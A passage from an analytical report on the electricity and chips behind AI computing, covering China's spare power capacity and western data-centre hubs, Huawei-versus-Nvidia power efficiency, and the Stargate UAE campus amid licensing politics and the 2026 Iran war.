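Outside peak hours, China has a lot of spare generating capacity. Its power plants ran for an average of 3,119 hours in 2025, 312 fewer than the year before, according to gmt8press' *By the end of 2025, the total installed power generation capacity* (2026). Fossil-fuel plants, nearly all of them coal, produced about 6,100 TWh. Their capacity was 1,539 GW, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wind, Solar Power Installed Capacity Exceeded 1,800 GW for First Time* (2026), so they ran at about 45 percent of their maximum. Running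 them at 50 percent would produce roughly 625 TWh more, almost as much as officials expect electricity demand from computing to grow by 2030. Fishman regards this as a fallback, "not preferable" but "doable". It would mean burning more coal, though China has promised that its emissions will peak before 2030.

Spare generation does not guarantee data centres a connection to the grid. They already use more than 10 percent of the electricity in northern Hebei, near Beijing, and an engineer at the local grid company told Yicai that connecting a large site to a high-voltage substation there takes at least three to five years. A typical American wait is about as long, though northern Virginia's utility has quoted seven years. Electricity is evidently still a problem in northern Hebei, though Rui Ma, who runs a media company covering Chinese technology, found on a 2025 tour of China's AI centres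 that people there considered it a "solved problem".

### Sending computing to the west

Beijing's main answer is to build data centres where electricity is plentiful. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme grew out of a 2021 plan and has eight official hubs. Four serve the large cities of the east and the south-west, and the others are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. The programme sends work that can wait, such as training models and storing data, to the west and keeps services that need a fast reply in the east. The state magazine Beijing Review claims in *The Race to Power AI* (2026) that building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east.

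Electricity use at the hubs has grown by 39.5 percent a year over the past three years, and by 66.5 percent in Inner Mongolia, according to *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026), the Hong Kong newspaper am730's summary of an official report. In 2025, China had 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. In August 2026, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed agreements for projects worth $20.3 billion with companies including ByteDance, according to the Global Times, though announced projects often end up smaller than planned.

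Many of the early data centres in western China stood idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported that centres built with local governments' support were using only about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Centres had spare capacity despite the chip shortage because local governments had often bought small batches of different chips, which could not be combined into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. The recent growth in electricity use suggests that some centres have since filled up, but part of that growth comes from new centres.

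Distance from users matters little for chatbots, because signals cross China in a small fraction of a second and someone waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice the delay. It does matter for share trading and online games. For AI, the greater difficulties are probably moving very large amounts of data and finding engineers who will live in the west.

Despite the programme, coal still supplies about 70 percent of data centres' electricity, according to an International Energy Agency estimate quoted by Beijing Review. AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026) reports that renewables supplied only 11 percent in 2023 and that the government's target for 2030 is 80 percent. The Hong Kong summary describes a narrower target that covers only new data centres at the hubs and is much easier to meet.

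Some of China's wind and solar power goes to waste because the grid can't move or store it (curtailment). The official plan allows for about 10 percent of the country's wind and solar output to go unused, and up to 15 percent in some regions. At the 2025 level of output, 10 percent would be about 255 TWh, more than all of China's computing centres used that year. Surpluses have at times pushed prices in Shandong and Sichuan below zero on sunny or windy afternoons.

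Data centres can use only part of this surplus. Pei Shanpeng, a director at one of China's big state power companies, told a conference that their demand is inflexible. Chips are so expensive that their owners run them as hard as they can, day and night. Trials have found some room for adjustment. In August 2026, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei cut their demand by more than 100 MW within about ten minutes during an evening peak. Batteries could also store afternoon power for use at night, and the plan calls for China's newer kinds of storage, mostly batteries, to grow from 136 GW to 300 GW by 2030.

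### Using electricity in place of better chips

Cheap power helps China most directly by letting it run inefficient chips. Huawei, for example, links hundreds of its Ascend 910C chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis compared it with the GB200 NVL72, then Nvidia's most powerful system.

*Huawei's and Nvidia's systems, 2025*

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
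|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Calculations a second (thousand trillion, 16-bit) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as many calculations per second but uses 3.9 times the power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much electricity. For inference, where memory speed often matters more, the ratio is about 1.8. Both companies have since announced newer systems, so these ratios may have changed.

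The extra electricity that Huawei's system uses costs little compared with the system itself. Nvidia's system would need about 242 kilowatts to do the same calculations, so Huawei's uses 317 kilowatts more, or about 440 with cooling. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $230,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the roughly $8 million that the Financial Times reported the system sold for.

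CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation* uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that chokepoints turn from "hard stops" into "cost taxes" if China can train models on larger clusters of weaker chips. It proposes a rule of thumb called Watt's Law, in which AI capability depends on the available power multiplied by how efficiently a country turns that power into AI output. It argues that power supply, "not silicon", now limits how quickly anyone can install new computing capacity.

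Epoch AI's survey found five times as much AI computing capacity in the United States as in China. Applied crudely, the rule would put the two countries roughly level, because China has 2.4 times America's electricity and Huawei's system gets about 1/2.3 as much computing from each kilowatt-hour. The rule misses this gap because it leaves out the number of chips.

To match a 1 GW data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, a Chinese company would need about 2,960 of Huawei's systems, which contain 1.1 million 910C chips and draw 2.3 GW. In an average week of 2025, China added enough wind and solar power to supply the extra 1.3 GW. But Huawei planned to make only about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, so 1.1 million would take nearly two years to produce at that rate. If Huawei met its 2026 target, the 600,000 chips would draw about 1.2 GW with cooling and use 0.1 percent of China's electricity.

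More electricity can't make up for missing chips, because a chip that gets more power than it was designed for speeds up only slightly and soon overheats. Adding weaker chips also reduces efficiency, since a larger cluster spends more time moving data between chips and has more parts that can fail.

China's forecast for 2030 assumes far more chips than the country has now. The forecast increase of 630 TWh a year is an average of 72 GW, enough to run about 35 million chips like the 910C constantly. That is almost 60 times Huawei's planned output for 2026. Other Chinese companies also make chips, newer chips will use more power each, and some of the increase is for ordinary computing, but the forecast still depends on China largely overcoming its chip shortage. Grid planners may reasonably prefer to overestimate demand rather than underestimate it.

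One sign of progress is a cluster in Zhengzhou that the computer maker Sugon opened in the summer of 2026. The Global Times, which visited it, calls it China's first entirely home-grown cluster with 100,000 chips and says it could handle 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for AI inference. The newspaper also claims that such a design works only with China's grid, which is hard to believe. If the chips use about as much power as Huawei's, the cluster needs around 200 MW, and xAI built a site of similar size in Memphis with rented turbines. If the newspaper's estimate is right, one to two million such chips could serve all of China's current demand for inference. At the same power per chip, they would need 2 to 4 GW, which China could easily supply.

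The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence than any of these calculations that they were short of chips rather than electricity. Until the American rule of November 2026 restricted the practice, they rented Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, paying for foreign electricity while power plants at home ran at a third of their capacity.

### How long each shortage could last

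The United States lacks electricity in the places where companies want to build data centres, and lacks the equipment to deliver it. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build, according to The Straits Times. Orders for on-site generators suggest that the shortage could ease within a few years, though probably later in crowded areas such as northern Virginia. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing tougher rules on data centres, which could prolong the shortage.

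China may even help end the American shortage. Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the United States depends heavily on imported transformers, some of them Chinese. Both countries gain from that trade, which contradicts the claim that their contest is zero-sum. But Beijing could also withhold transformers in a dispute, as it did with rare earths.

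Export controls make China's shortage of chips harder to solve with money. The shortage will probably last at least until China's own EUV machines work, perhaps around 2030, and factories would then need more time to mass-produce chips. After that, China's electricity could become decisive if the United States is still waiting for power lines. In the meantime, most of China's new power stations will supply its factories, electric cars and air conditioners.

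## The Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates

A country that leads in AI but is short of electricity can also build data centres abroad. The most ambitious attempt so far is a campus of up to 5 GW near Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE provides the site, the electricity and much of the money, and American companies provide the chips.

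### The campus and its partners

The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser, controls G42. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*, G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The first 200 MW will probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, The Times of Israel reported.

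The UAE's AI minister put the cost of the campus at more than $30 billion, apparently for all 5 GW (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026). Reuters gives the same figure for the first gigawatt alone, which is far more plausible because a gigawatt usually costs $40 billion to $50 billion.

In December 2025 the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected the first 200 MW to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By October 2026 this phase was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In November, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* summarised a market report that predicted a start before the end of the year. That would be a delay of about three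 months, which is short for a construction site within range of Iranian missiles.

The market report lists later stages of 250 MW every quarter. At that rate Khazna would finish the first gigawatt in late 2027 and all 5 GW about four years after that. In October 2025 G42 gave a more cautious estimate of three years for the first gigawatt, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A year later, all stages after the first still existed only as plans, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

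The six Gulf monarchies have only 1,056 MW of data centres in operation, 476 MW of it in the UAE, according to Al Bayan. That total is not much more than the 946 MW Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 2 alone.

Most of the campus is for American companies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Five years of imports at the maximum rate would total 2.5 million chips, the number Syed and colleagues give for the whole campus, or one for every 2 kilowatts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that a G42 executive said the company was discussing the remaining 4 GW with big American cloud companies. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Google and Microsoft among them.

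### Is the electricity cheap?

Running at 5 GW all year, the campus would use 43.8 TWh, about a quarter of the country's current electricity use. Syed and colleagues report that gas supplies 68 percent of the country's electricity and nuclear 23 percent. The four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi, can produce 5.6 GW, so the finished campus would need most of their output. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building 5.2 GW of solar panels with enough batteries to deliver 1 GW day and night. The campus would need five such projects to run on solar power alone, so much of its power will probably come from gas.

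Al Bayan gives electricity prices for data centres of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai, compared with the 6 cents assumed for the United States in earlier examples. The extra cent in Abu Dhabi would cost a 1 GW site about $88 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of the chips, but it means that cheap electricity is not a reason to build there. Cooling is also harder, since temperatures can reach 50°C and water is scarce. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 chips cooled by evaporation would use up to 34 million litres of water a year, so 100,000 chips could need over 3 billion. Immersing the servers in liquid would save 98 percent of that water.

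Building in the UAE is not much faster than in the United States, either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that, not counting the war, it takes 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) suggests that companies also plan data centres in the Gulf to win over its investors. Gulf investments in AI have reportedly reached about $300 billion.

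### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is pursuing a similar strategy through Humain, an AI company its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030, with chips from Nvidia and AMD and a partnership with Amazon. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 processors, but Syed and colleagues find a firm commitment to only 18,000, or 3 percent of that number. Humain has also looked for American tenants, and in November 2025 it announced a 500 MW data centre with xAI.

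### The bargain

Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was already a founding partner of the American Stargate programme. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return, Washington would license the chips.

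American officials had been using licences this way for some time. Exports of advanced chips to the UAE have needed one since 2023. G42 promised to remove Huawei's equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Even after Trump's announcement, the US government did not approve any chips for G42 until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting rules. At 2 kilowatts a chip, G42's allowance would use about a third of the campus's first 200 MW, so the remaining chips would need other licences. The first batch of chips has arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

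The promise about China appears to bind G42 more than it binds the UAE. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, a month before the licences were granted, and China remains the UAE's largest trading partner.

Qatar got better terms on paper a year later. Its national AI company may receive a third of the chips in the country's deal, compared with a fifth for G42 in the draft.

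### Who could cut off whom

*Ways to interrupt computing at the campus*

| Who acts | What they could do | How soon it would hurt | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Refuse licences for new chips | Over several years, as the installed chips age | Running the old chips for longer |
| OpenAI or Oracle | Withdraw models and close accounts | Within hours | Open-weight models on chips that G42 controls |
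| UAE government | Switch off the power or seize the chips | Within minutes | Moving users to data centres elsewhere |
| Iran | Attack with drones or missiles | Within minutes | Air defences and spare sites |

The UAE could act faster than Washington but would do less harm. The campus's first 200 MW is less than 1 percent of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI could send its customers' requests to other sites, though a training run in Abu Dhabi would stop. The UAE would lose future chips and put its large investments in America at risk. A less visible danger for Washington is that someone in the UAE might copy a model's weights or let a Chinese company use the chips under another name.

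If an American company withdrew its models, the UAE could use ones developed by Abu Dhabi's own institutions, such as Jais, which specialises in Arabic, and K2 Think. These are weaker than the best American models, but a ministry could continue its work with them.

### American control or Emirati leverage?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, defended the Gulf deals in 2025 by arguing that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Huawei's. On this view, the campus extends American control, because the host needs new licences every few years and its companies come to depend on American software. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC agreed in November 2026 to use an OpenAI system to coordinate production planning and sales. A company that has rebuilt its planning around one supplier can't switch to another quickly. According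 to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the UAE and Qatar have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on secure supply chains for AI.

Critics in Congress saw the deal as moving a strategic asset to a country whose government also does business with Beijing. Their worry has a precedent in oil. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company can set the terms before it invests, but the host government can rewrite them once the company has spent its money on wells or mines. Gulf governments took over much of their oil industry from Western companies in the 1970s.

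A host country would gain less leverage by seizing chips than by seizing oil wells, because chips lose most of their value in four or five years and the country could not legally get more. The Emiratis are also paying for construction at Stargate UAE, so if chip deliveries stopped, G42 would be left with expensive, empty buildings. The UAE would have more leverage if American companies came to need the Gulf for several gigawatts of training. It could then ask for looser security conditions or military protection, and the Americans would have something to lose by refusing.

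The UAE already has financial leverage. Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic decided to seek some of it despite his reservations about enriching dictators. A company seeking such investment has reason to lobby Washington for generous licences.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran justified the attacks by pointing to American support for the industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

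In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. There is no report of damage to the campus.

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April, but the strait was still effectively closed on 23 April, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). In its assessment that month, Epoch AI went through the ways a long closure could affect AI:

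- *Electricity.* The closure cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas. Gas prices rose by about 70 percent in Europe and Asia but not in the United States, whose export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more American gas.
- *Chip factories.* TSMC's electricity cost less than 3 percent of its revenue in 2024, so it could pay far higher prices. The Gulf also supplies a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, but they could probably outbid other buyers.
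- *Gulf data centres.* Epoch AI rated the risk to them as medium to high, mainly because investors would now regard the region as dangerous.
- *Gulf money.* Epoch AI thought this the most important direct effect, since lost oil income leaves less to invest. It put the flow into AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total spending that may soon exceed $1 trillion.

Epoch AI concluded that the war would not be "a huge deal" for AI unless it escalated dramatically, but warned that this judgement could soon be out of date. Later events in the Gulf have mostly supported its conclusion. The UAE has not cancelled the project, but in September six people told Reuters that it was revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls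 and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the campus over several sites would protect its total capacity better than it would protect any single site. Ten sites of 500 MW would each be visible from space and need their own substations and cables. The UAE's head of cyber security wants to protect that infrastructure too, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Distances within the UAE are short enough to train one model across several sites, but an attack on any of them could interrupt the training run.

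Insurance may cost more than electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that were a yearly price, covering a $40 billion site would cost $2 billion a year, more than three times its electricity bill at Abu Dhabi's price. Their own scenarios assume lower premiums. With a six-month delay and premiums of 0.5 percent, a data centre in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States. With a one-year delay and premiums of 1 percent, it would be worth 7.8 percent less.

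The World Economic Forum (2026) expected investors to start favouring places that are harder to attack and easier to insure. An article by the Middle East Institute argues that Gulf governments will keep building anyway, because they consider AI too important to their economies to stop. Both could be right if those governments pay more of the cost themselves.

### Building abroad to avoid the queue at home

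The Gulf can relieve only a small part of an American power shortage. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE together were aiming for 8 to 10 GW of AI computing, according to CSIS, compared with the 100 GW that American AI data centres might need by 2030. In its April assessment, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres.

OpenAI also plans far more capacity in the United States than the 1 GW it has announced in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's American Stargate sites will exceed 9 GW by 2029. In August 2026 OpenAI leased an additional 10 GW campus, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

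An Epoch AI ranking in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts four of today's five largest AI sites in the United States and one in Malaysia. The five largest sites projected for 2030 are all in the United States. The Malaysian site is weak evidence that American companies are escaping abroad, because its owner, DayOne, grew out of the Chinese data centre company GDS.

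Foreign sites would matter more if connecting to the American grid became harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that one more year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they studied, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada are American allies with cheap power and cold weather, and unlike the UAE, they are not under Iranian shelling. An AI leader with several possible hosts can also refuse any one host's demands.

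Building data centers abroad does not relieve a shortage of chips. While memory is scarce, each gigawatt of computing capacity installed in Abu Dhabi leaves a gigawatt less for other places, unless the chips would otherwise have gone unused for lack of power.
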